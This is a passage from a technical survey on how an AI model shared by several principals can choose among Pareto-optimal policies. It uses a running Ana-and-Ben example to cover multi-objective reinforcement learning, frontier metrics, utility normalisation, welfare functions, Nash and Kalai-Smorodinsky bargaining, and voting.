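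Alegre and colleagues also show how to use the stored policies for weights that weren't used in training. In each state, the agent estimates the value of each action under every stored policy, using the new weights, and takes the action with the highest estimate. The resulting policy is at least as good as the best stored policy for those weights, and it is optimal if the stored set contains a best policy for every choice of weights.

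When the designer knows the transition probabilities exactly, Li and colleagues offer a quicker method. They prove that the policies at neighbouring corners of the polytope almost always differ in only one state. Their algorithm solves one weighted sum to find a first corner, then evaluates every policy that differs from it in one state and discards the dominated ones. It builds the convex hull (the smallest convex shape containing a set of points) of the current corner and the remaining policies, keeps the Pareto-optimal faces, and repeats the process from the corners of those faces. With 5 states and 5 actions there are 3,125 deterministic policies, but only 20 of them differ from any given policy in one state. The algorithm visits every corner of the frontier once, so it can still take a very long time if there are very many corners.

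For larger problems, researchers train a set of policies and look for gaps in the current frontier. *PA2D-MORL* (2026) describes a method that finds the biggest gaps and fine-tunes the policies next to them.

### Which policies to keep, and when T matters

A convex coverage set contains a best policy for every choice of weights. P, Q and R form one for Ana and Ben. A Pareto coverage set contains a policy for every point on the frontier. If the assistant can't use lotteries, this set consists of P, Q, R and T.

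If it can, the frontier has infinitely many points, each a mix of P and Q or of Q and R. Other mixes may not be Pareto-optimal. Q dominates an even mix of P and R, for example, so the designer has to know which policies are neighbours. With two principals, the designer can find the neighbours by sorting the corners by Ana's utility. Finding them is harder with three or more, which is one reason Li and colleagues keep track of faces as well as corners.

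A smaller set of policies can serve as an approximation. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* (2026) reports how closely mixtures of a few policies' occupancy measures match those of policies trained for particular weights. On a simulated hopping robot, going from 3 policies to 15 reduced the average mismatch only by about half, from 0.443 to 0.231.

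A designer who allows lotteries can ignore T, since an even mix of Q and R dominates it. Without lotteries, T may be the only plan of the four that both Ana and Ben would accept. Suppose Ana could get 3 and Ben 6.5 without a shared assistant. P and Q give Ben less than 6.5, and R gives Ana less than 3, but T gives them 4 and 7. No search over weights would find T.

There are good reasons to rule out lotteries. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, nobody should accept a policy for running a dam that has some chance of emptying the reservoir onto a town, however good its other outcomes are. T matters most for decisions that come up once, because when the same decision comes up every day, the assistant can alternate between Q and R and get averages of 4.5 and 7.5 without randomizing.

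Alternating works because the policy depends on the past. A deterministic robot in the corridor that ignores its history has only two policies, "always right" and "always left". Neither dominates the earlier policy of trying right once and then going left, which requires the robot to remember its first try. A Pareto coverage set for deterministic agents therefore has to include policies with memory. Li and colleagues point out that in an early dynamic-programming method of this kind, the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of steps.

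### Scoring the average or averaging the scores

Some rules for choosing a policy use a score that is not a weighted sum, such as the product of the principals' utilities. For a policy with uncertain results, there are two ways to apply a score $u$ to the returns $\mathbf{R}$:

$$u\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{R}]\big)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\mathbb{E}\big[u(\mathbf{R})\big]$$

The first method scores the expected returns. The second method scores each run separately and then averages the scores. For the even mix of Q and R, the first method gives 4.5 × 7.5 = 33.75. Under the second, a run that ends in Q scores 7 × 6 = 42 and one that ends in R scores 2 × 9 = 18, so the average is 30. The two methods always agree when the score is a weighted sum instead of a product.

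Hayes and colleagues recommend using the utility of the average outcome when people care about results over many runs, and the average utility of the outcomes when they care about a single run. A commuter with a flexible employer can let early days make up for late ones, but one who pays a fine for each late arrival can't.

Two policies can rank differently depending on whether we score their average outcomes or score each outcome before averaging. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Röpke, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a patient who wants a treatment that is effective and comfortable, and scores treatments by the product of the two. Treatment A has an even chance of being fully effective with no comfort or fully comfortable with no effect, which averages (0.5, 0.5). Treatment B gives 0.45 of each for certain. A's averages dominate B's, but A always scores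 0 and B always scores 0.2025. The paper therefore proposes a larger solution set, chosen by comparing whole distributions of outcomes, which keeps policies like B.

Their argument is convincing for one patient with two goals, but it doesn't carry over directly to two principals. A coin toss between P and R gives Ana 6 and Ben 5 on average, while plan S gives them 5 and 4. The product of the averages is 30 for the toss and 20 for S. If we score each run separately, the toss gets only 14 (the average of 10 and 18), so S ranks higher even though Ana and Ben both prefer the toss. The patient's product score expresses the patient's own preferences, but here the designer chose the score, and applying it to each run overrules both principals.

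If the numbers are the principals' own utilities, a designer who wants a Pareto-optimal policy should score the expected returns. If they are physical quantities such as money or waiting time, the designer must account for each principal's attitude to risk in each run before combining results across principals.

The best policy is also harder to compute when each run is scored separately, because standard planning methods find the best way to continue from each state and ignore what happened before. With a product score, an extra unit for Ana is worth more if Ben has already done well, so the agent has to keep a running total for each principal. When the expected returns are scored instead, the best action in one state depends on what the policy does in all the others. The occupancy table makes this easier to handle. If the score is concave, maximising it over all achievable tables is a convex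 optimisation problem, which existing methods can solve reliably.

### One policy for all weights

Kubo and colleagues (2026) use this fact to train a single policy that takes the weights as input. Here, each of their objectives represents one principal.

Instead of a weighted sum, they use a smooth version of the Tchebycheff score. It starts from an ideal point, which is at least as high as the best return each principal could get, and measures how far each principal falls short of it. Each shortfall is multiplied by that principal's weight, and the best policy is roughly the one with the smallest maximum. In full, with ideal values $I_k$, returns $f_k$, weights $\omega_k$ and a smoothing constant $\tau$, the score is

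$$u(\mathbf f,\omega)=-\tau\log\sum_k\exp\!\Big(\frac{\omega_k(I_k-f_k)}{\tau}\Big)$$

For Ana and Ben, the ideal point is (10, 9). With a weight of 0.25 on Ana's shortfall and 0.75 on Ben's, and no smoothing, the larger weighted shortfall is 1.5 for T, 2 for R, 2.25 for Q and 6 for P. T has the smallest value, so the score selects it, although no weighted sum would. If lotteries are available, the same kind of score can select mixtures. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it selects a lottery that gives Q with a probability of about 0.84 and P otherwise. Kubo and colleagues prove that the smooth score has exactly one best point for each set of positive weights, that this point is always Pareto optimal, and that every Pareto-optimal point is the best point for some weights. A small change in the weights moves the best point only slightly, unless a weight is close to zero.

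The system has two neural networks, an actor and a critic. The actor takes the state and the weights and gives a probability for each action, while the critic estimates each principal's future return separately. During training, the program draws weights at random and adjusts the critic to fit the rewards that the agent has collected. It then calculates how much a slight rise in each principal's return would raise the score, and uses the results as temporary weights in an ordinary weighted sum. The principal with the largest weighted shortfall gets the largest temporary weight. The program shifts the actor towards actions that increase this sum, with a penalty for moving too far from the previous policy. After training, the principals can try new weights without retraining.

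For problems small enough to solve with tables, Kubo and colleagues prove that after $k$ rounds, the gap to the best score is at most a constant divided by $k$. They have no such proof for neural networks, so the evidence there comes from benchmarks.

### Measuring a frontier

The most common measure is hypervolume, the size of the region that a set of policies dominates, down to some reference point. With (0, 0) as the reference point, P, Q and R dominate an area of 51, and adding T raises it to 53. Another measure, sparsity, captures the gaps between neighbouring policies, so lower is better. It is the sum of the squared differences between neighbours when the policies are sorted by each principal's utility in turn, divided by the number of policies minus one. Sparsity is 34 for P, Q and R, and about 17 with T.

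If lotteries are available, T adds nothing that Ana or Ben could want, yet adding it improves both measures, and sparsity by a large amount. Hayes and colleagues make the same criticism of hypervolume, and add that one extreme policy can raise it a lot even if no user would choose that policy. Sparsity has another problem when the objectives belong to different people. It adds Ana's squared gaps to Ben's, so multiplying all of Ben's utilities by ten would make his gaps count a hundred times as much, even though his preferences would be the same.

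The expected-utility metric is easier to interpret. It averages, over many sets of weights, the score that a user with those weights would get. Another option is to measure the largest amount by which the set falls short of any frontier point. Without lotteries, a set that leaves out T would fall short of it by at most 1 unit for either Ana or Ben, because Q gives Ana more than T does and Ben only 1 less.

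Kubo and colleagues compared six methods on eight benchmark tasks with discrete actions, training each for two million steps with eight random seeds. Their method had an average rank of 1.75 on hypervolume, against 4.25 for the plain weighted sum. On expected utility its lead was much smaller, 3.12 against 3.38 for the next best, and the margins of error overlapped. Two other methods had clearly better sparsity. On eight simulated robot tasks, a simplified version tied for first place on hypervolume among the methods that don't learn a model of their environment. The method seems to cover more of the frontier, but these results don't establish that users would be much happier with the policies.

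### Versions for language models

In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) apply the idea of one policy for all weights to language models. They write the weights into the prompt, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and train the model to maximise the corresponding weighted sum of scores from automated judges. Their method, MAESTRO, is new mainly in how it picks the weights for training. After each batch, it shifts towards the weights for which the model currently scores worst. In their tests, concentrating on even weights worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness but made the frontier collapse for humour and helpfulness.

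The results below compare MAESTRO with four methods that use less compute than training a separate model for each set of weights. The scores are for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, a dataset of questions that often ask for something unsafe.

| Method | How the weights take effect | GPU hours | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | Averaging the parameters of one model per objective | 18.53 | 8.79 |
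| Bone Soups | The same, with models trained on mixed objectives | at least 18.78 | 9.48 |
| Rewards-in-Context | Target scores in the prompt | 20.12 | 6.60 |
| Panacea | Adjustable values inside the network | 20.37 | 7.72 |
| MAESTRO | Percentages in the prompt | 8.95 | 10.59 |

Training eleven separate models, one for each set of weights in the test, took 101.94 GPU hours. MAESTRO's advantage did not hold on every task. On a summarisation task, its hypervolume was 1.478 and that of Bone Soups was 1.470, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs. Bone Soups also had the better worst-case result across the weights.

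These results all come from Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. Without the training, it barely responded to the percentages, though a newer model might follow them better. The objectives were also qualities of an answer, not the goals of people who would have to accept a compromise. A shared assistant would also need a safeguard to keep principals from changing the percentages by editing the prompt.

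### More principals

Most of this evidence comes from problems with few objectives. Park and Sung (2025) note in *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that most benchmarks have between two and four objectives, and that the space to cover grows exponentially with the number of objectives. If the weights go up in steps of 0.1, there are 11 combinations for two principals, 66 for three, 1,001 for five and 92,378 for ten. Lee and colleagues report about 9 GPU hours for each separate model. At that rate, a separate model for each combination would take more than 9,000 GPU hours for five principals.

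A single policy conditioned on weights avoids the separate runs, but it still has to learn what to do across the whole space. Some results are encouraging. *One Model for All* (2026) describes another language-model method of this type, which had a higher hypervolume than a weighted-sum baseline on a task with six objectives. In *GraphAllocBench* (2026), an agent that allocates resources performed fairly steadily with up to 20 objectives. However, each objective depended on a different product and always improved with more of it, so the problem was much simpler than most disputes between people.

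Park and Sung's solution is to merge objectives. In a simulated road junction, they gave each of 16 incoming lanes its own reward, based on how long its cars waited. Their program learned to combine the 16 rewards into 4 weighted averages and trained the agent on those. They prove that if every weight in the averages is positive, a policy that is Pareto optimal for the merged rewards is also Pareto optimal for the originals. When they dropped this condition, the hypervolume fell to zero. When they kept it, the hypervolume was 37.9 times that of the same algorithm trained on all 16 rewards. In 16 dimensions, an advantage of about 25% in each is enough to produce that ratio.

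Merging has a drawback that matters more for people than for lanes. The agent can only use weights that are mixtures of the four averages, so it can't reach some of the frontier. If one principal has a small share in all four, no mixture will put that principal first. The other way to save effort is to set a rule for choosing a point before searching, and then look only for that point. The principals would then have to agree on the rule before seeing what each of them would gain or lose by it.

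## Choosing a point on the frontier: weights, bargaining and welfare functions

Any rule for choosing among Pareto-optimal policies has to weigh one principal's gains against another's, which is difficult because the units of utility are arbitrary. Moving from plan Q to plan P raises Ana's utility by 3 and lowers Ben's by 5, but if we multiply all of Ana's utilities by ten, the same move raises hers by 30 and still lowers Ben's by 5.

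A designer can put the utilities on a common scale before combining them, or use a rule whose choice doesn't depend on the scales. (Voting rules, which use only each principal's ranking, avoid the problem in another way.)

### Putting utilities on a common scale

The simplest repair rescales each principal's utilities so that the worst option scores 0 and the best scores 1, then adds the scores. According to *Fair Utilitarianism*, in 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow credited this idea to Abraham Kaplan. Ana's utilities run from 2 to 10 and Ben's from 1 to 9. Both ranges are 8 wide, so the scaling doesn't favour either principal. Q gets the highest total, 1.25, while P, R and T get 1 each.

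Adding a sixth plan, worth −4 to Ana and 1 to Ben, changes the assistant's choice even though all five existing plans dominate it. The new plan stretches Ana's range to 14, so each of her units counts for less. R now scores 1.43 and Q 1.41, so the assistant switches to R and Ana loses 5 units. Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a similar example in *Welfarist Control Design* and warn that this exposes the choice to manipulation. Ben, for instance, could gain by suggesting plans that are terrible for Ana.

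One way to prevent this is to fix the scale over all the options the principals might ever face, rather than only today's. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* recommends this for two more reasons. If the designer rescales for each decision, the group can end up choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. Rescaling also treats every decision as equally important to everyone, even when one principal hardly cares about it. The practical drawback is that the designer has to know where today's options fall among all those that could ever arise.

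There is a serious argument for scaling utilities to a range. Arrow required that the group's ranking of two options depend only on how each person ranks those two. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, illustrates the problem with a small example. One person's utilities for three options are 1, 0 and α, and another's are 0, 1 and α. Arrow's condition forces the group to rank the options the same way whether α is 0.01 or 0.99, although the third option is nearly the worst for both people in the first case and nearly the best in the second. In 1999 Dhillon and Mertens weakened the condition so that such differences could count. They proved that the only method satisfying all their axioms is to scale each person's utilities from 0 to 1 and add them with equal weights.

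The method still uses only the two ends of each scale. *Statistical normalization methods* illustrates this with Sophie, who is unsure which moral theory is true and treats the theories rather like principals. She is 99% confident in a version of utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and 1% confident in a theory on which every lie is absolutely wrong. Once she scales both theories from 0 to 1, a single lie on the second theory counts as badly as ten billion lives of agony on the first. She therefore may not lie to a murderer to save her family, even though she is only 1% confident in the second theory. A principal who sorts all options into "fine" and "unacceptable" would have the same kind of advantage over one with mild preferences and a few extreme fears.

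The paper favours equalising the variance of each principal's utilities, which is their average squared distance from the mean. All-or-nothing preferences have a large variance for their range, so this method scales down their utilities. The aim is to give every party an "equal say", though the paper acknowledges a possible objection that nobody can be unfair to a theory. That objection is much weaker when the parties are people.

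Ana's and Ben's utilities both have a variance of 7.44, so this method also selects Q. It still selects Q after we add the plan worth −4 to Ana, but it would switch to R if that plan were worth −10 to her, so it is less sensitive to bad options but still affected by them. It also requires knowing how likely each option is to come up, and the principals may disagree about that.

*Normalising utility as willingness to pay* gives some other scalings a more intuitive meaning. One, for example, is based on how much you would pay to have a decision made at random instead of by your worst enemy. Equalising the variance has no such interpretation, which may make it harder to explain to principals.

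The third repair is to judge everyone's outcomes by an outside standard, such as money, minutes of waiting or a measure of health. In Hall and colleagues' running example, a grid operator has to limit how much solar power each household feeds into the grid, and can count the kilowatt-hours each one loses. Nobody can misreport a meter reading, but a lost kilowatt-hour may matter more to one household than to another. If it does, the division is fair only according to the operator's model. Money has the same weakness, because a rich principal will pay more than a poor one to avoid the same inconvenience.

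### The main rules

A welfare function turns the principals' utilities into one score. The weighted sum, which Harsanyi's theorem supports, is the most common. Maximin, usually associated with the philosopher John Rawls, scores a policy by the utility of the worst-off principal.

The generalised Gini function lies between the two. It lists the utilities from lowest to highest, $u_{(1)}\le u_{(2)}\le\dots$, and adds them up with weights that never increase along the list:

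$$\sum_k v_k\,u_{(k)},\qquad v_1\ge v_2\ge\dots\ge 0$$

Equal weights make this function an ordinary sum, and putting all the weight on the first term makes it maximin. The function is easy to confuse with the Gini index, which measures only inequality. Hall and colleagues compare an outcome that gives two people losses of 1 and 2 with one that gives them losses of 3 each. The second scores better on the Gini index, although both people are worse off.

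The $p$-means are another family that runs from the sum to maximin. For $N$ principals with positive utilities, the score is

$$M_p(u)=\Big(\frac1N\sum_i u_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

At $p=1$, the power mean of the principals' utilities is their average. As $p$ falls, low utilities count for more. The limit at $p=0$ is the geometric mean, which ranks policies by the product of the utilities, and the limit at minus infinity is the minimum.

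The last two rules come from bargaining theory and start from the disagreement point $d$, which is what each principal gets without an agreement. The Nash solution maximises the product of the principals' gains over that point, $\prod_i(u_i-d_i)$. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each principal the same fraction of the largest gain that principal could get from any acceptable agreement, and makes that fraction as large as possible.

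Suppose that Ana and Ben each get a utility of 0 if they don't share an assistant, and that they allow lotteries. The table shows what each rule selects, first with the original utilities and then with Ana's multiplied by ten. Both columns give Ana's results on her original scale so that they can be compared.

| Rule | Original utilities | Ana's utilities × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal sum | Q (7, 6) | P (10, 1) |
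| Maximin | (6.375, 6.375) | R (2, 9) |
| Gini, with weights ¾ and ¼ | (6.375, 6.375) | P (10, 1) |
| $p$-mean with $p=-1$ | Q (7, 6) | (3.34, 8.19) |
| Nash | Q (7, 6) | Q (7, 6) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (6.8, 6.12) | (6.8, 6.12) |

The maximin policy is a lottery that selects plan Q with probability 7/8 and plan R otherwise. The Kalai-Smorodinsky policy selects Q with probability 0.96 and R with probability 0.04, which gives each principal 68% of their best possible utility.

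Changing Ana's unit multiplies her numbers by ten, so the sum now favours her. Maximin selects Ben's favourite plan, because every plan now gives Ana at least 20 and Ben always appears worse off. The Nash product becomes ten times as large for every plan, so its ranking of the plans stays the same.

Hall and colleagues, building on older results in social choice theory, work out which rules for ranking options are possible, given how far a designer can compare the principals' utilities. They require the ranking to respect unanimous preferences, to be continuous, and to depend, for any two options, only on the principals' utilities for those two. A designer who can compare gains between principals, but not levels, has to use a weighted sum. A designer who can tell only who is worse off is limited to rules that depend on one position in the order, such as the worst off or the median, and adding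 a condition about equality leaves only the worst-off rule, maximin. If both gains and levels are comparable, the score is an average of the utilities plus a term that depends on inequality.

If the principals' utilities can't be compared and there are at least three options, the only remaining rule is dictatorship. The designer can avoid this by letting the ranking also depend on a fixed benchmark outcome, which leads to the Nash product. This removes the need to compare utilities, but the designer must choose a benchmark and defend it.

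Even the Nash solution trades utilities off at some rate, because the policy it selects also maximises a weighted sum in which each principal's weight is one divided by their gain. For Q, the weights are 1/7 for Ana and 1/6 for Ben. Each weight depends on the available options and on the other principal's utilities. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* therefore classes the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions as collective normalisations, whereas scaling from 0 to 1 treats each principal separately.

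### Axioms for the two bargaining solutions

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists the four axioms that only the Nash solution satisfies:

1. The result is Pareto optimal.
2. If swapping the two parties leaves the problem unchanged, they get the same utility.
3. Changing the zero or the unit of one party's utility scale doesn't change the result.
4. Removing options that the parties weren't going to choose doesn't change the result.

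The fourth axiom is Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives, which shares its name with Arrow's condition but says something different.

Ana and Ben's problem shows why only one answer satisfies all four axioms. The third axiom lets us measure Ana's utility in units of 7 and Ben's in units of 6, so that Q becomes (1, 1). On these scales, no available policy has a total above 2. The totals for P, T and R are about 1.6, 1.7 and 1.8. Suppose a bigger problem made available every pair of non-negative utilities with a total of at most 2. That problem is the same for both parties, so the first two axioms require (1, 1). Ana and Ben's problem is the bigger one with some options removed, and (1, 1) is still available, so the fourth axiom requires the same answer, Q.

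*The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (Nakada and Nakamura, 2025) treats a version of the fourth axiom as the key one and notes that criticism of it led to alternatives such as the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Kalai and Smorodinsky kept the other three axioms and replaced the fourth with a monotonicity condition. Under this condition, if the options change so that Ben could get at least as much as before whatever utility Ana gets, while Ana's best possible utility stays the same, then Ben must not end up with less.

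The Nash solution can violate this. Say the assistant finds a way to carry out P that gives Ben 5.5 instead of 1. The product for P is now 55, the highest of any policy, so the Nash solution moves from Q to P. Ben drops from 6 to 5.5 because his least favourite plan became better for him. Under Kalai-Smorodinsky, he would rise from 6.12 to about 6.64.

Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, removing P lowers Ana's share from 6.8 to about 5.4, even though the solution never used P. The solution gives each principal an equal fraction of the most they could get, and without P, Ana's maximum falls from 10 to 7.

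Which flaw is worse probably depends on where the options come from. If the principals propose them, the Nash solution seems safer, because under Kalai-Smorodinsky Ana could gain by proposing plans that suit only her. If engineers add options as they improve the agent, monotonicity matters more, since a principal who expects to lose from an improvement has a reason to block it.

With more than two principals, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution can leave everyone with nothing even when all of them could gain. Suppose one plan is worth (1, 0, 1) to three principals, another is worth (0, 1, 1), and disagreement is worth nothing to each. In any lottery over these outcomes, the third principal gets as much as the other two combined, so the only way to give all three the same fraction of their maximum possible gain is to give them nothing. Designers can avoid this by maximising the smallest fraction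 first and then raising the others where possible.

Peitler and Schlag's objection to the Nash solution, that it doesn't fit Harsanyi's assumptions about the group's ranking, applies to Kalai-Smorodinsky too.

### Should bargaining strength count?

The disagreement point strongly affects the result, but Garrido-Merchán notes that designers usually leave it implicit. Suppose Ben finds another assistant that would give him 5 on his own, while Ana would still get 0. Ben now gains only 1 from Q. The Nash solution moves to a lottery that gives Q with probability about 0.47 and R otherwise, worth (4.33, 7.6). The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution also moves in Ben's favour, to about (4.62, 7.43).

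If Ana and Ben rule out lotteries, R and T tie for the highest Nash product, at 8. *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) explains that researchers usually assume a convex set of options so that there is exactly one Nash solution.

The main argument for letting Ben's alternative count is that it would count in a negotiation. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) cites a result that when two rational parties take turns making offers, their agreement approaches the Nash solution as they become more patient. A principal who expected to do better by negotiating might refuse any other rule. But according to the same paper, real negotiators hold on to initial offers, dislike losses and settle early, so their agreements usually fall well below the Pareto frontier. An agent that computed the Nash solution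 might therefore give both sides more than they would get by haggling.

But Ben doesn't need 7.6 to take part, because the 6 he gets under Q is already better than his alternative. He gets the extra 1.6 because he would lose less than Ana by walking away, and it leaves her 2.67 worse off. This may seem reasonable if Ben earned his alternative, for example by building his own assistant, but it is much harder to defend if he simply has more money.

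When the solution depends on the disagreement point, principals also have a reason to change that point. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) notes that a better fallback strengthens a player's position. Damaging the other side's fallback also helps. If Ben's alternative is worth 0 but he can threaten to leave Ana with −5, the Nash solution becomes (6, 6.6), which is better for him than Q. This is a serious problem for Critch's hope that shared systems could prevent an arms race. Two states that expect to bargain over a shared AI system would each gain by first building a rival system, even if neither wanted to use it.

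Attitudes to risk also affect the result. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, two agents divide a pie. One agent's utility equals its share, while the other agent is risk-averse and its utility equals the square root of its share. The Nash solution gives the first agent two thirds of the pie, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives it about 62%. The risk-averse agent gets less under both solutions, although the agents differ only in their attitude to risk.

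It seems best to use the real disagreement point only as a minimum. The designer would exclude any policy that leaves a principal worse off than without the agent, then choose among the rest with the Nash product or another rule, measuring gains from a benchmark that no principal can shift, such as no service. With a benchmark of (0, 0) and a minimum of 5 for Ben, the Nash product still selects Q.

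Principals with stronger claims can get larger exponents in the product. Hall and colleagues suggest basing the exponents on investment, priority or the number of people each principal represents. If Ana spoke for three people and Ben for one, exponents of 3 and 1 would give about (7.95, 4.42) without the minimum. That leaves Ben below 5, so with the minimum the designer would have to stop at (7.6, 5).

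Principals can sometimes reduce their conflict before dividing anything. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* considers two agents who bargain over a single good and then discover that it has two separate aspects. If they value the aspects differently, each can take more of the one it values more, and on average both do better than under the original agreement.

### What people think is a fair compromise

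Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested the sum against the Nash product. They asked people in the US to choose the "best compromise" among three health proposals affecting three equally large groups. In one scenario, the first proposal saved the groups $51, $1 and $1 per medical visit, the second saved them $1, $101 and $101, and the third saved each group $51. The second has the largest sum and the third has the largest product.

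The Nash product and the sum disagreed in 18 scenarios of the main test. In those scenarios, 116 of 216 answers matched the Nash product and 37 matched the sum, while guessing would have given about 72 each. When participants saw charts of the outcomes, between 145 and 165 answers matched the Nash product. Moore and colleagues also found a preference for the Nash product over maximin.

This is fairly good evidence that people dislike compromises that leave one group with almost nothing. It is weaker evidence about which rule to choose for a shared agent, because the groups' gains were already in the same units, so the product's main technical advantage didn't matter, and the participants were judging from outside with nothing at stake. The two rules also agree most of the time, disagreeing in 17% of scenarios with randomly drawn outcomes, 15% of cases in a large dataset of everyday moral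 dilemmas, and under 1% of cases in a dataset about self-driving car accidents.

### A small portfolio of policies

*AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods for training language models on conflicting preferences. It finds that the welfare and bargaining methods improve fairness, but the results depend strongly on the welfare function. A designer who is unsure which welfare function to use could offer several policies that together work well for many of them.

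Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, do this for the $p$-means. They look for a set of policies such that, for every $p$ from minus infinity to 1, at least one of them achieves a fraction α of the best possible score. Their algorithm works upwards:

1. Start at $p_0=-\ln N/\ln(1/\alpha)$. For this $p$ and anything lower, the $p$-mean is at most 1/α times the smallest utility, so the best policy for $p_0$ is good enough for all lower values.
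2. Search for a higher $p$ up to which the current policy is still good enough. A policy's score never falls as $p$ rises, so if its score at the lower end of an interval is at least α times the best score at the upper end, it is good enough everywhere in between.
3. Find the best policy for the new $p$, add it to the set, and repeat until $p$ reaches 1.

The size of the set grows at most in proportion to $\ln\kappa/\ln(1/\alpha)$, where κ is the ratio of the largest possible reward to the smallest. This bound doesn't depend on the number of people, but raising the precision from α = 0.9 to 0.99 makes it about ten times as large.

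Kim and colleagues tested the method on three problems. In the first, a simulated disaster, an agent distributed aid among 12 groups of neighbourhoods. One policy guaranteed 71% of the best score for every $p$, two guaranteed 90% and four guaranteed 99.8%. Four policies that were each the best for a randomly chosen $p$ achieved only 89%. The second problem used data from ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends health information to mothers by automated phone messages and must choose which mothers also get a call from a health worker. One policy achieved 92% on this problem, and seven achieved 100% after rounding.

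The algorithm had to solve for the best policy 69 times to find those seven. A version that always tests the middle of the weakest interval needed only seven solves and achieved 99%. In the third problem, a taxi choosing among four routes, the guarantee fell from 97% to 87% when the set grew from three policies to eight. Kim and colleagues attribute this to randomness in training. In all three problems, the agent chose from policies that Kim and colleagues had already trained, so the percentages are relative to the best of those, and a better policy might exist outside the set.

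For Ana and Ben, Q alone is never more than 6% below the best score for any $p$, so it hardly matters how much extra weight they give the worse-off principal. But this depends on the units of their utilities. If Ana's utilities are multiplied by ten, Q falls a third short of the best score under maximin. A portfolio of this kind covers disagreement about inequality but doesn't solve the problem of comparing utilities.

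The approach also suits an organisation like ARMMAN better than a group of principals. ARMMAN can compare how the policies affect older or less educated mothers, who are stakeholders, and choose one itself. Ana and Ben would still have to agree on which policy in the portfolio to use.

### Fair at each step or over the whole run

An agent that acts repeatedly can apply a welfare function at every step or to each principal's total utility over the run. In either case, it can score the expected utilities, or score the utilities of each possible outcome and average the scores. Hall and colleagues compare the four resulting criteria on a small example.

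A controller has to assign a task twice, and each agent gets a score for its share of the work, where lower is better. Each time, the controller can give the whole task to one of two agents, which gives that agent a score of 10 and the other 0, or split it, which gives each a score of 8. The controller's goal is to keep the higher of the two agents' scores as low as possible.

| Policy | Each step, expected | Each step, actual | Whole run, expected | Whole run, actual |
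|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split both times | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Take turns | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Toss a coin each time | 10 | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| Toss a coin for who goes first, then take turns | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

Splitting the task both times is best only under the criterion in the second column. It gives each agent a total cost of 16, compared with 10 for taking turns. If the agents care about their totals, a controller that requires a fair result at every step will choose a dominated policy. The expected criteria have a different weakness, which is that they rate tossing a coin each time as no worse than any other policy, even though half the time one agent ends up with both tasks and a cost of 20.

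Hall and colleagues then simulated a bus company with 13 buses. Six served a city, three served a suburb, and four were spare. Demand in the city varied from day to day, and buses sometimes needed maintenance. Each day the controller divided the available spares, and an area's utility was the waiting time this saved its passengers. The simulation covered seven days and ran 1,000 times. Maximising the sum sent more of the spares to the city, where they saved more time in total. Maximin narrowed the gap, in ways that depended on the criterion:

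- Scoring the actual result each day kept the two areas equal every day, but both saved less time over the week than under the other criteria.
- Scoring expected results made the areas nearly equal in a typical week. In a week when city demand was always high, it left a large gap.
- Scoring the actual totals made up for earlier inequality as the week went on, and the gap at the end was much smaller in both kinds of week.

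For most shared agents, equalising the actual totals seems most sensible, provided the utilities already reflect each principal's attitude to risk. However, applying a curved score to each run can make the agent reject a gamble that every principal wants. Hall and colleagues also point out that principals may not want the running totals to go back forever, since an allocation from ten years ago probably shouldn't affect today's.

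Totals are harder to handle when the agent keeps replanning. Many controllers plan several steps ahead, carry out the first step, and then plan again. In a simulation of households that share a power grid, Hall and colleagues found that a maximin plan gave one household no grid power in the first few steps and made up for it later. If the controller replans after every step, that household may never receive the power it was due later.

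They then reduced the capacity of the lines serving three of the households. Maximin spread the extra cost across everyone in the plans, but in the simulated outcome the household with the largest load behind the weak line bore even more of it than when the controller only minimised total cost. Total cost was also 13% higher under maximin and 4% higher under the Nash product. There is still no general proof that a controller of this kind will be as fair over a whole run as it is in each of its plans.

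## Choosing by votes over policies

A designer who can't put the principals' utilities on a common scale can hold a vote instead, because voting rules use only each principal's ranking of the options.

### What behaviour reveals

An agent that learns what people want by observing them has particular trouble putting their preferences on a common scale. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much an agent can learn about a reward function from various kinds of evidence, given unlimited data. A principal's choices between lotteries over whole courses of events determine the returns except for their zero point and unit, so the agent can't tell from these choices whether Ana cares more than Ben.

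We can infer the scale of someone's returns from their mistakes only if we assume how careless they are. A common model supposes that people choose wrongly more often when two options are close in value. If we double someone's returns in this model and also make them twice as careless, they choose each option as often as before.

Watching a principal act optimally reveals even less, because many reward functions have the same best actions but rank the other policies differently. If Ana always picks plan P, we don't learn whether she prefers Q to R. This weakens the case Alamdari and colleagues make for voting over policies. Their argument relies on the limits of what behaviour can reveal, but their method needs each principal's ranking of all policies, so a designer would also have to ask the principals to compare policies.

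### Arrow's theorem

Suppose three principals rank three options as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting between pairs goes round in a circle. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that other methods run into trouble too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions for a method that turns individual rankings into a group ranking:

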